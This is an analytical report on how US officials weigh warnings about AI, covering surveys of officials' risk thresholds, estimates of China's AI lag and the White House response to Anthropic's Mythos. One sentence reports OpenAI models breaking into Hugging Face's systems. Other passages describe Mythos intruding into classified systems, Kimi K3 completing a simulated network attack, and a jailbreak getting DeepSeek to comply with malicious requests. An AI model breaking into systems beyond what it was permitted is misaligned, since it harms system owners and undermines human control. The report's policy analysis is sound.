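A stated limit resembles the action threshold in the earlier formula, because it marks the point where a respondent thinks the risk outweighs the benefits of AI leadership. Suppose three officials each put the probability of catastrophe at 2 percent, but the highest probabilities they would accept are 0.5, 5 and 20 percent. A report with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises all three estimates to 7.5 percent. The officials believe the report equally, but it changes only the second official's view of whether the risk is acceptable, because the first already considered it too high and the third's limit is still well above the new estimate.

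Differences in priors can be just as important. If one official puts the chance of losing control of AI at 15 percent and a colleague puts it at 75 percent, the first would need a report with a likelihood ratio of 17 to reach the colleague's starting point. Such a report would be 17 times as likely to appear if control were going to be lost as if it were not. The two officials could still disagree after reading the same warnings for years.

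Officials may also disagree about whether to expect a warning at all. When IST asked whether reliable warning signs would precede an AGI-like system, 39 percent were confident, 5 percent were very confident and 39 percent were sceptical. An official who expects clear signs can reasonably take some comfort from their absence, but a sceptic has much less reason to, so even a year without warnings could widen their disagreement.

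Respondents who think the risk already exceeds their limit don't need another warning to persuade them. When IST asked about the most significant gaps in defending against AI threats, 59 percent chose speed of response and 48 percent chose legal and regulatory frameworks. In optional written comments, some added that the government had no framework for turning an identified risk into a decision. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that respondents were clear on this, but since it comes from comments, we don't know how many of the 111 would agree.

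In the foreword, retired general Jack Shanahan and IST's chief executive, Philip Reiner, conclude that practitioners' verdict is largely correct but has not been enough to make institutions act. That is plausible, but the survey is weak evidence for it, because some respondents had left government and IST did not report what any of them had recommended while in office. Respondents also disagreed on a remedy. When asked to weigh development speed against safety, 38 percent wanted a balance, 32 percent leaned towards safety and 29 percent towards speed. An official may think the risk is far too high and still oppose slowing down if she expects a rival to build the same systems anyway. The threshold formula assumes that acting prevents the harm, which she doubts.

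### Who answered

IST recruited respondents through its professional networks and referrals, and offered each $150. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that this probably attracted too many people who consider AI an important policy issue. About 93 percent had already engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85 percent dealt with AI's risks and opportunities in their jobs. The results therefore describe national security officials who know the subject, and may not reflect the views of a general or cabinet member who rarely thinks about it.

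Of the 350 people IST invited, 239 did not complete the survey, so the 63 percent of respondents who expected AGI-like systems by 2032 may not be representative of all invitees. The share among all invitees could range from about 20 percent, if none of the nonrespondents expected such systems by then, to 88 percent, if all of them did, though neither extreme is likely.

The Future of Life Institute funded the survey and partnered with IST on it. The institute also hosts a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. IST says its funders do not determine its conclusions, and many of the results are unhelpful to a campaign for such a ban. For example, a majority of respondents put the risk of extinction within 50 years below 1 percent. The partnership could still have affected which questions IST asked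 and who agreed to answer them.

IST also measured priors and limits only once, so the survey does not show how respondents' beliefs would change after reading a report. The updates in the examples above are what Bayes' rule would require, but these officials might change their beliefs by more or less.

### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) shows beliefs changing between two surveys, one of 524 elected county, municipal and township officials in spring 2022 and one of 504 in May and June 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two, in November 2022.

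| Share of local officials | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative | 35% | 55% |
| Expect it to be positive | 37% | 22% |
| Think the government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats who think so | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans who think so | 43% | 68% |

The gap between the parties on regulation fell from 32 points to 16 over that year. Hatz and colleagues cannot rule out other influences, but ChatGPT is the obvious candidate. Officials could try it themselves, which may have persuaded them more than another expert forecast would have.

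Democratic and Republican officials expected broadly similar harms and benefits from AI but differed much more over policy. This suggests that they disagreed less about the danger than about the downsides of acting, with Republicans presumably seeing greater downsides to regulation. If so, more evidence of danger might do little to reduce their disagreement over policy. But these officials were thinking mainly about surveillance, misinformation and jobs, so the pattern may not hold for loss of control over AI.

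### What legislators say

Surveys of legislators reveal more about their views on regulation than about their views on AI's dangers. In late 2021 and early 2022, 129 state legislative offices, about 2 percent of those invited, answered a survey that Jacobson and colleagues published in January 2026. About 73 percent chose the statement that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern over one that called them fairly easy to address.

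The survey's most useful question for producers of warnings was whom legislators should listen to on AI. Republicans ranked private companies a standard deviation higher than Democrats did, while Democrats gave more weight to international bodies and, less clearly, the federal government. On specific questions about ethics or security, the parties ranked academics about equally. The same warning might therefore reach quite different audiences depending on whether it came from an AI company or a university, although these rankings don't measure whom respondents believe.

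More recent polls provide less evidence. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) describes an anonymous poll of 40 Ohio legislators on 2 March. In the poll, 73 percent of Democrats and 28 percent of Republicans wanted federal regulation. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans, so the 7 percent of Democrats who preferred state regulation were probably one person. Only 3 percent of respondents thought people should avoid AI, and none of the published results concerns catastrophic risks from AI.

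Congressional aides, who often read reports on a legislator's behalf, seem less divided. According to HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS*, 57 percent wanted "a reasonable combination" of federal and state rules, with almost no difference between the parties. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) takes this as strong support for a decentralised approach. But few people would say they oppose something reasonable, so the wording may have produced part of the agreement.

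Public statements cover more politicians, but they are a poor measure of private beliefs. *What Washington Says About AGI* used AI models to find and score what every member of Congress had said about AGI, and warns that the results are noisy. A member who has said nothing about extinction may disbelieve the warnings, may never have read them, or may fear sounding foolish. In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI asks parliamentarians it briefs to sign a statement about the threat from superintelligence. Its report *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat* says more than 100 had signed by February 2026. Signing in public takes more commitment than answering an anonymous survey, but without a comparison group nobody can tell how many signatories the briefings persuaded and how many already agreed.

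### What officials know about the technology

Between June 2023 and January 2024, researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, interviewed 30 people, mostly analysts and officials, and ran an exercise with 16 senior officials. *Communicating trust and uncertainty in AI-enriched intelligence* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) concluded that decision-makers' technical knowledge of AI "varied greatly". The researchers were studying intelligence that analysts produce with AI, rather than warnings about AI, and they did not test anyone's knowledge. Still, an official who does not know why a system makes errors will probably also struggle to judge a report on what that system can do.

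Officials in one study were more willing to trust AI's findings when sources that did not use AI supported them. Looking for such corroboration is sensible for people who cannot check the method, but it is harder to do with warnings about frontier models, because the laboratory that built a model may be the only source of information about it.

Many politicians feel they know too little about AI. Across the 2022 and 2023 surveys, 52 percent of the local officials felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI, and 30 percent felt adequately informed. In Britain, Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) found that 44 percent of MPs were optimistic about AI, but only 23 percent felt they understood what it would mean for citizens and society. These figures reflect how well informed politicians feel, which may be a poor guide to how much they know.

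IST's respondents knew much more about AI than most officials, but several of them complained that senior officials lacked technical expertise and relied on companies' claims. Some respondents also struggled with the survey's probabilities. For each timeline, IST asked for the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of the event. The years should never get earlier as the chance rises, but 17 of the 111 respondents gave them in an impossible order, and two more gave them exactly backwards, probably because they had misread the labels. Haste could explain many of these mistakes, but if specialists make them, a minister may also misread "a 10 percent chance by 2028" in a briefing.

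### Whether the dates explain the differences

The date of a survey clearly matters when researchers repeat the same questions, as they did with local officials, but it explains much less when the questions differ. The state legislators and the first group of local officials answered within months of each other, before ChatGPT. Among the legislators, Jacobson and colleagues found no significant difference between the parties on whether to start regulating AI now, but the local officials' parties were 32 points apart on whether the government should regulate it at all. Only about 40 Democratic offices answered the legislators' survey, but that was probably enough to detect a 32-point gap. The wording, or the kind of person who answered, is a better explanation than the date.

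The Ohio poll and the IST survey began only two months apart, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos appeared between them. Mythos might have made IST's respondents more worried, but it isn't needed to explain why the two groups sound so different. Ohio's legislators were not choosing between probabilities of catastrophe, and most did not work on AI for a living.

Events during and just after the IST survey make its figures harder to use now. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, midway through the survey, and some respondents wrote that their forecasts had shortened in recent months. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that when people responded may have affected their answers, but do not compare early answers with late ones. The survey closed six days before OpenAI published its account of how its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That incident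 may have changed many respondents' estimates of the chance of losing control, though not necessarily in the same direction. IST could find out by asking the same 111 people the same questions again.

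## How Washington has read China's AI progress

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before it answers. DeepSeek claimed that R1 outscored OpenAI's o1 on several tests. A week later the American chip designer Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value in a day, and President Trump called R1 a wake-up call for American industry. Officials and companies have since cited Chinese models to support almost opposite policies. The models and many of their test scores are public, so outsiders can check these interpretations better than they can check the claims in most intelligence disputes.

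### What people knew before R1

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2023 | The hedge fund High-Flyer sets up DeepSeek, and Chinese media publish admiring profiles |
| May 2024 | DeepSeek releases V2, which is cheap enough to start a price war in China |
| Autumn 2024 | Some Pentagon employees reportedly use DeepSeek's chatbot |
| November 2024 | DeepSeek previews a reasoning model, about ten weeks after OpenAI's first |
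| December 2024 | DeepSeek releases V3 and puts the cost of its final training run at under $6 million |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1, and American technology shares fall |

The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion article, collects some of the early signs of DeepSeek's progress. Chinese profiles of the company described its pursuit of human-level AI and the floor area of its new office. SemiAnalysis, an American firm that studies the chip industry, had published several pieces on the company's abilities. The article acknowledges the benefit of hindsight. Plenty of Chinese start-ups had big ambitions and flattering press, so the details in the profiles did little to distinguish DeepSeek from the rest. DeepSeek's models, which anyone could try, were far better evidence.

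Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said afterwards that R1 had surprised them. The Cipher Brief infers that the intelligence agencies had probably done some initial research but given no warning. That is plausible, but officials who had dismissed a warning or never read it would have been just as surprised. Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, gave better support for the inference when he told The Washington Times (2025) that the agencies had historically not watched technological and economic targets well enough. Ellis had recently arrived with new leaders who wanted to change the CIA's priorities, so he risked little by criticising its past work.

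Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI said the company had told National Security Council members and Energy Department representatives that it was four to six months ahead of its competitors, according to an AI-assisted summary by The Washington Times (2025) of its own reporting. The newspaper said DeepSeek's progress called this estimate into question. But DeepSeek's R1 came out a little over four months after OpenAI's first reasoning models, within the estimated range. Measured from the full version of o1, released in December, the lag was under two months. The estimate may have been roughly right about timing but left officials unprepared for who would catch up and how cheaply.

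On the public record, this looks most like a case of markets and politicians being surprised by something specialists had been following. Government readers probably received no clear warning. No public evidence shows that anyone wrote one and a recipient discounted it, but a classified assessment from late 2024, along with a list of who read it, could change that conclusion.

The reaction to R1 may also have been excessive. In August 2026, SemiAnalysis's *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claimed that nobody had used R1 for economically valuable work. That is surely an overstatement, since the app topped the download charts in more than 120 countries. Still, officials who concluded in January 2025 that China had caught up were further from the truth than those who concluded it was a few months behind.

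### R1 as evidence about export controls

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with those rules, but the Commerce Department banned its sale to China in 2023. DeepSeek said it had trained V3 on 2,048 H800s.

Some readers took R1 as proof that the export controls had failed, because a Chinese company had come close to the frontier anyway. This reading assumes that the controls were meant to keep China away from the frontier, that DeepSeek really did manage with few chips, and that American laboratories could not copy its efficient methods and run them on far more hardware. If they could, the methods would help both countries, and the one with more chips would still gain more.

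Others took R1 as a sign that the controls were working. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued within days that V3's low cost was roughly in line with the long-term fall in training costs, and that the United States should tighten the controls. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. This view assumes that DeepSeek would have done much better with more chips, and that the controls had not yet had time to take full effect. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the controls because it competes with DeepSeek. So does Nvidia, which wants to sell chips to China and whose chief executive called the controls a failure in May 2025.

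The controls may also be pushing Chinese engineers to find new methods, Mike Kuiken, a member of a congressional commission on China, suggested, according to The Washington Times. That would count as a failure of the controls only if the engineers found methods they would not have looked for otherwise. This is far from certain, since American laboratories have plenty of chips and still work hard to cut costs.

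R1 alone could not show whether export controls were working. A model like it might well have appeared in early 2025 whether the controls delayed China by a few months or had no effect, so its release does little to favor either possibility. R1 is strong evidence only against the claim that controls would keep China years behind, which few of their defenders were making by then.

Purchase records would help more, since they would show how many chips DeepSeek had and when it got them. Tracking how far Chinese models lag behind American ones would also help more. The lag should grow as old chips wear out and American companies build larger data centres if the controls work slowly, but stay flat or shrink if chips hardly matter.

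Distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one, complicates assessments of the gap between American and Chinese AI. *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that on 8 September 2026 the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of aggressively distilling American models. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) summarises an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the United States should lead by about 13 months because it has about 16 times as much computing power for training. The think tank estimates that distillation removes roughly half of that lead, leaving about six and a half months. If this is correct, chip controls hold Chinese laboratories back while distillation lets them partly catch up, so the lag alone cannot show how well the controls work. The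 estimate depends heavily on how one converts computing power into months.

### SMIC, Huawei and the sale of Nvidia chips

Officials had already had this argument about hardware. In July 2022 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, reported that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC had produced a 7-nanometre chip for mining bitcoin. Smaller numbers mean a more advanced manufacturing process, and the Commerce Department had blacklisted SMIC in December 2020 partly to stop it from making chips at 10 nanometres or below. The discovery was good evidence that SMIC could make some 7-nanometre chips, but because mining chips are small and simple, it was weak evidence that SMIC could make complicated ones in bulk. The department restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, but the discovery may not have caused the restrictions, which also covered AI chips and supercomputers.

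On 29 August 2023, Huawei began selling a phone with a 7-nanometre SMIC processor while Gina Raimondo, the Commerce Secretary, was visiting China. Three weeks later she told a House committee that she had no evidence that China could make such chips "at scale". Examining one phone can't show how many of SMIC's chips were faulty. But companies rarely launch flagship phones without expecting to make millions of them, so the launch was some evidence of scale.

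In April 2024 Raimondo told *60 Minutes* that the phone showed the controls were working, because its chip was years behind American ones. Mike Gallagher, the Republican who chaired the House committee on China, had already treated the same phone as a reason to cut off Huawei and SMIC altogether. Raimondo was comparing the chip with the best American chips and Gallagher with what the rules were supposed to prevent, and both comparisons were fair. SMIC does not publish its yields, the share of its chips that work, which would have helped to show whether it could compete or was making the chips at a loss.

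By 2025 the dispute concerned Huawei's Ascend AI chips. In April the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a deliberately weakened chip. Jeffrey Kessler, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, then told a House hearing that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 Ascend chips that year. He also warned members against a false sense of security, saying China was catching up quickly. In July the administration reversed its decision on the H20.

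In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much stronger chip, if the U.S. government received 25 percent of the proceeds. Bloomberg reported that officials had concluded that Huawei already offered systems of comparable performance and could make a few million of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026. The Commerce Department put the new policy into its licensing rules in January.

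The increase from 200,000 to a few million in six months need not be dishonest, because the two figures are for different years, but the later figure did suit the policy. If Huawei can supply Chinese companies with equally good chips, selling them American ones adds little to China's capability and earns money. Otherwise, each sale adds to that capability. A high estimate of Chinese capability usually supports tougher measures, but here it supported a more lenient one. Anyone checking these estimates for politicisation should therefore look at which decision an estimate served rather than whether it was alarming.

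Chinese companies' purchases could have tested the estimate, since few would pay extra for Nvidia's chips if Huawei's were as good and as plentiful. But Beijing has undermined this test by discouraging companies from buying Nvidia's. In November 2026, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) described Chinese laboratories as under pressure from export controls, still-maturing chip technology and a crackdown on distillation. That description fits better with a shortage of good chips than with the confident estimate of December 2025.

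### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

In September 2025 CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that testers compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. The best American model solved over 20 percent more of the software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. An American model of similar ability cost 35 percent less on average. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

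Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, called CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek models an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and announced that American AI "dominates". The South China Morning Post's *Tech war* (2025) attributed the phrase "adversary AI" to the report, but in NIST's announcement Lutnick used it to describe the evaluation. His summary was more one-sided than the results. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, the best DeepSeek model scored 89.0 percent and GPT-5 scored 89.8.

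CAISI's own wording also deserves some scrutiny. In December 2025, CAISI (2025) described Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1, particularly in cyber and mathematics. Kimi scored 50.5 percent on one cyber test, up from V3.1's 36.7, a gain many readers would not call modest. Both models scored 40.0 percent on the other. CAISI published these scores, so readers can judge the description for themselves.

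The most disputed evaluation came in May 2026, when CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own results implied about two months. V4's lag varied enormously between tests:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract reasoning (ARC-AGI-2, not public) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Software (PortBench, not public) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
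| Cyber (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32%, partly estimated |
| Software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Mathematics (PUMaC 2024) | 96% | 95% | 96% |

To turn such scores into one number, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations called item response theory. It treats each model as a student with a single level of ability and each task as a question with a single level of difficulty:

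probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI then plots the best American and Chinese models by release date and measures how far the Chinese trend lags. V4 scored close to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

The method assumes that a single ability explains a model's results in every subject, which fits V4 badly because it had nearly caught up in mathematics but was far behind in abstract reasoning. CAISI also gave its five subject areas equal weight, so in V4's results the one abstract-reasoning test counted as much as three mathematics tests combined. A different but reasonable weighting would have produced a shorter lag. However, models now score so high on the mathematics tests that these can hardly show a lag, and DeepSeek could not have trained V4 on the unpublished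 tests, which are therefore probably the better guide to how V4 handles unfamiliar work.

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that CAISI probably had a political agenda, noting that CAISI's chart shows China falling further behind while an index from the private firm Artificial Analysis shows a fairly steady gap. The suspicion is reasonable, given Lutnick's statement and the Action Plan's instruction to assess foreign models. But CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. It also reported that V4 was cheaper than the comparable American model on five of seven tests, which would not help a politician argue that Chinese AI is inferior. There is much stronger evidence of politicisation in Lutnick's summary than in the scores.

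CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026), its next report, weakened the impression that China was falling further behind. It compared the Chinese model, released in June, to GPT-5.2, released in December, which implies a lag of about six months. In cyber, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, released in February, which implies a lag of about four months. Some of this apparent gain may be due to the choice of tests. GLM-5.2 scored almost the same as V4 on software, science and mathematics, with 42 percent against 44 on PortBench and 91 against 90 on GPQA-Diamond, but its results don't include the abstract-reasoning test, one of V4's weakest subjects. An official who saw only "eight months" in May and "six months" in July would have thought that China was gaining quickly.

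### Kimi K3, the threat and the also-ran

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which immediately topped a popular coding leaderboard. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, David Sacks argued that such progress showed the United States must not slow its AI companies with excessive regulation. He had drawn a similar lesson from R1 eighteen months earlier, writing that it showed Trump was right to rescind President Biden's executive order on AI.

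A week after the release, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 performed well below the best American models. On 41 tasks that involved attacking a web browser's software, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the leading models did so on 20 tasks on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading models. Lutnick presented the assessment as proof of American dominance, while another member of the administration treated the same model as a threat.

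Both men could be right, because a country can lead and still worry about losing its lead. But neither reading addresses the most worrying result, which is that K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended companies without human help if someone gave it initial access. The simulated network had no active defenders, so real networks would be harder to attack. For a hospital's security staff, what K3 can do matters much more than how it compares with American models. Anyone can run a model once its developer has published its weights, the numbers that make it work.

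Journalists' comparisons were just as sensitive to the choice of test. *Bloomberg Businessweek*, in an article that appeared in Spanish as El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), asked seven models to build an online coffee shop. Most built a fully working site, and the job cost $11.91 with K3 and $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5. An easy task like this can show differences in price but hardly any in ability. Rankings also depended on when they were checked. The Korea Times notes that K3 ranked third in the world on one index in July and ninth by mid-September, although the model had not changed.

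### How many months behind

| Source | Comparison | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023, general ability | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models since January 2026, general ability | 4 months on average |
| UK AISI | Leading open-weight and closed models, cyber only | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five subjects | About 8 months |
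| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall and cyber | About 6 and 4 months |

Anyone can download an open-weight model, whereas people can use a closed model only through its developer. The best open-weight models are now mostly Chinese, so measuring China's lag overlaps with measuring the lag of open-weight models, but the two aren't the same. Epoch AI's figures for them can both be correct because they cover different periods. The figure for China covers more than three years, including a period when the lag reached 14 months, while the figure for open-weight models covers only 2026.

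How far open-weight models lag behind the frontier depends heavily on the kind of task. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a lag of four to five months on short exercises that test one skill. On longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 was nearly seven months behind and V4 was further behind. The institute thinks the lag is shrinking, because it had measured six to ten months through most of 2025. It warns that its results apply only to cyber and that it probably underestimated open-weight models slightly because it did not tune them for the tests.

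Analysts also have to decide how to measure the lag. Companies release models in jumps, so a Chinese model's capability usually falls between those of two American ones. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that one can measure from the American model just above it, from the one just below, or between smooth lines drawn through all the results. Readers discussing *How far behind are open models?* put V4 five months behind when they matched it with American models from November 2025, and eight or nine months behind when they matched it with slightly older ones. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb used Artificial Analysis's index and got 2.2 months for the same model.

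Even one organisation's figures can give two estimates of the same gap. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026), published by Epoch AI, also reports an average gap of 8 points on Epoch's capability index. Epoch AI says the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points would take almost seven months, not four. The estimates probably differ because the best closed models have recently improved in large jumps, which widen the gap in points immediately but the gap in months only as time passes.

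The most widely quoted figure, a 2.7 percent American lead, was the least helpful. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026) reported it from Stanford University's AI Index, which put the top American model ahead by that margin in March and concluded that the performance gap had "effectively closed". As Heffernan shows, the percentage compares ratings of 1,503 and 1,464 on a website where people vote for the better of two answers. The zero point of such ratings is arbitrary, so the percentage is meaningless. Adding 1,000 to both ratings would cut it to 1.6 percent without changing either model. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 39-point difference means that people would prefer the American model's answer about 56 percent of the time. This small lead reflects which answers voters prefer, and voters seldom test whether a model can break into a network.

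These estimates leave out unpublished models, and they may also understate the lag because of distillation. *GLM-5.2 is the new best open model* argues that distilled models do better on benchmarks and common tasks than on unusual tasks. V4's results fit that pattern, but they would also fit a model whose developers had concentrated on mathematics. For released models, a lag of four to eight months seems the safest summary.

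### Whether a longer lead would reassure anyone

Amodei wrote in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down before Chinese projects overtake them. By that argument, an official who believes China is eight months behind can accept a longer pause than one who believes the gap is two months, which would allow only a very short pause.

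Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, doubts that the measured gap between American and Chinese models has much influence in Washington. People there have kept describing China as catching up or about to win, even though tests have kept showing Chinese models behind. She thinks they are still reacting to the shock of DeepSeek, and that they mistake Chinese plans for achievements and resources for useful capabilities. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it can't turn the surplus into computing power without advanced chips. On a visit to Washington, she asked people how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer.

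An official who can name no lead that would reassure her is unlikely to change her mind when CAISI revises its estimate. Qian's finding doesn't prove that anxiety is the cause, however, and it rests on conversations with an unspecified number of people. Published estimates run from two months to nine, and none covers unreleased models, so an official who knows this has sensible reasons to want a margin. She may also think that every extra month of lead is worth having, in which case no lead would be enough, though she could still say how much safety she would give up for another month.

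## How the US government has received warnings about American frontier models

Fear of losing to China also affects how officials receive warnings about American models, but in 2025 they gave other reasons, too, for setting such warnings aside. At an AI summit in Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. He also suggested asking who benefits when a dominant company requests safety rules. In October, David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it frightened people to get rules that would hurt smaller competitors. He was replying to an essay in which Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, admitted he was afraid of the technology.

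Neither man gave a probability of disaster. Vance was mainly worried about the downsides of caution. Sacks objected to the source, Anthropic, which he thought would warn whether or not there was a danger. A convincing demonstration by someone else might answer Sacks's objection, but it would not address Vance's concern.

### Mythos and the order Trump declined to sign

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but offered it only to a small group of vetted customers, because the model was so good at finding security flaws in software. The flaws included some in the systems of banks, governments and hospitals, according to *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, an AFP report in The Straits Times. Anthropic gave up sales by limiting access, which made its warning harder to dismiss as marketing, although calling a model too dangerous to sell widely also generates good publicity.

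Raw Story's *Panicked White House scrambles as 'red flashing light' warns of insidious risk* (2026) describes days of round-the-clock alarm among senior officials. The officials then met almost daily for months to discuss possible guardrails, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished as Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s going to be fine’: Trump rebuffs rising alarm over AI dangers* reports that during Trump's visit to Beijing that spring, his administration signalled interest in negotiating guardrails with China.

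Officials drafted an executive order that would have given the government access to the most powerful models for up to 90 days before their release. AI companies reportedly wanted 14 days. Trump planned to sign the order on 21 May, but Sacks, who had by then left his post, phoned him that morning and argued that it would slow innovation and hurt America in its race with China. White House staff had thought Sacks supported the order, but the night before the call he had begun to worry that a voluntary review might become mandatory, although the draft stated that it created no licensing requirement. Trump did not sign. The Washington Post reported that Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had also lobbied him, but Musk and Meta both said the conversations took place after Trump had decided.

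Earlier that month Sacks had said on his podcast that concerns about Mythos were legitimate and that the country needed defences against such models. But he thought government approval before release was "solving a problem that didn't really exist", because the companies were already keeping these models from the public. He accused "AI ideologues or doomers" of using Mythos to build a permanent bureaucracy. Because Sacks accepted the assessment of Mythos's capabilities but rejected the remedy, further tests would probably not have changed his advice.

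On 2 June Trump signed a smaller order, which asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). The Wall Street Journal credits Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, with getting it signed. In the twelve days between the two orders, the review period shrank by two thirds and different advisers prevailed, but no public evidence shows that Trump learned anything new about Mythos.

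The administration finished the framework for these reviews by its August deadline and discussed it with the companies but had no plans to publish it, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) found that smaller laboratories were unhappy about this. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, complained in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026) that the administration was failing to address security risks while threatening American innovation. As long as the framework is secret, outsiders cannot know which test results would lead officials to object to a release, so they cannot check whether officials apply the same standard to every company.

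### What the NSA told Senator Warner

The most alarming claim about Mythos reached the public second-hand. On 11 June Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a banking committee hearing that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours. He cited as his source General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the government's classified networks, and the military's Cyber Command.

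Twelve days later, an unnamed official gave the Associated Press a milder account, published by WTOP as *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had tested Mythos together through Project Glasswing, the company's programme for securing important software. The model had identified some vulnerabilities within hours, but the official said this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

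| Claim about the test | Who made it | Support in June |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos found flaws in highly sensitive systems | Unnamed official | Consistent with Warner's account |
| It took hours | Warner, citing Rudd, and the official | Both accounts agree |
| It broke in | Warner, citing Rudd | The official did not confirm it |
| It did so to almost all classified systems | Warner, citing Rudd | No second source |

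*Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the test was a red-team exercise, in which an organisation attacks its own defences to find weaknesses. Human red teams find weaknesses too, so finding some flaws is fairly weak evidence that Mythos is exceptional. Speed and breadth would be much stronger evidence, but only the speed has a second source. The result also depends on how much access the testers gave the model at the start, which neither account mentions.

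Warner may have turned "found a way in" into "broke in", or Rudd may have put it that strongly himself. The official may have played down the result to protect the agencies' reputation. A transcript of the briefing or the test report would show which account is accurate. Until one is available, the milder account is safer to believe. It is still serious, because a foreign intelligence service that learned of such flaws could have its own specialists exploit them.

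### Cutting off foreign users

The day after Warner spoke, the administration ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had just widely released Fable 5, a limited version of Mythos. The company complied by disabling both models for every customer, but said the potential security issue behind the directive did not justify it. The timing does not prove that Warner's claim prompted the directive.

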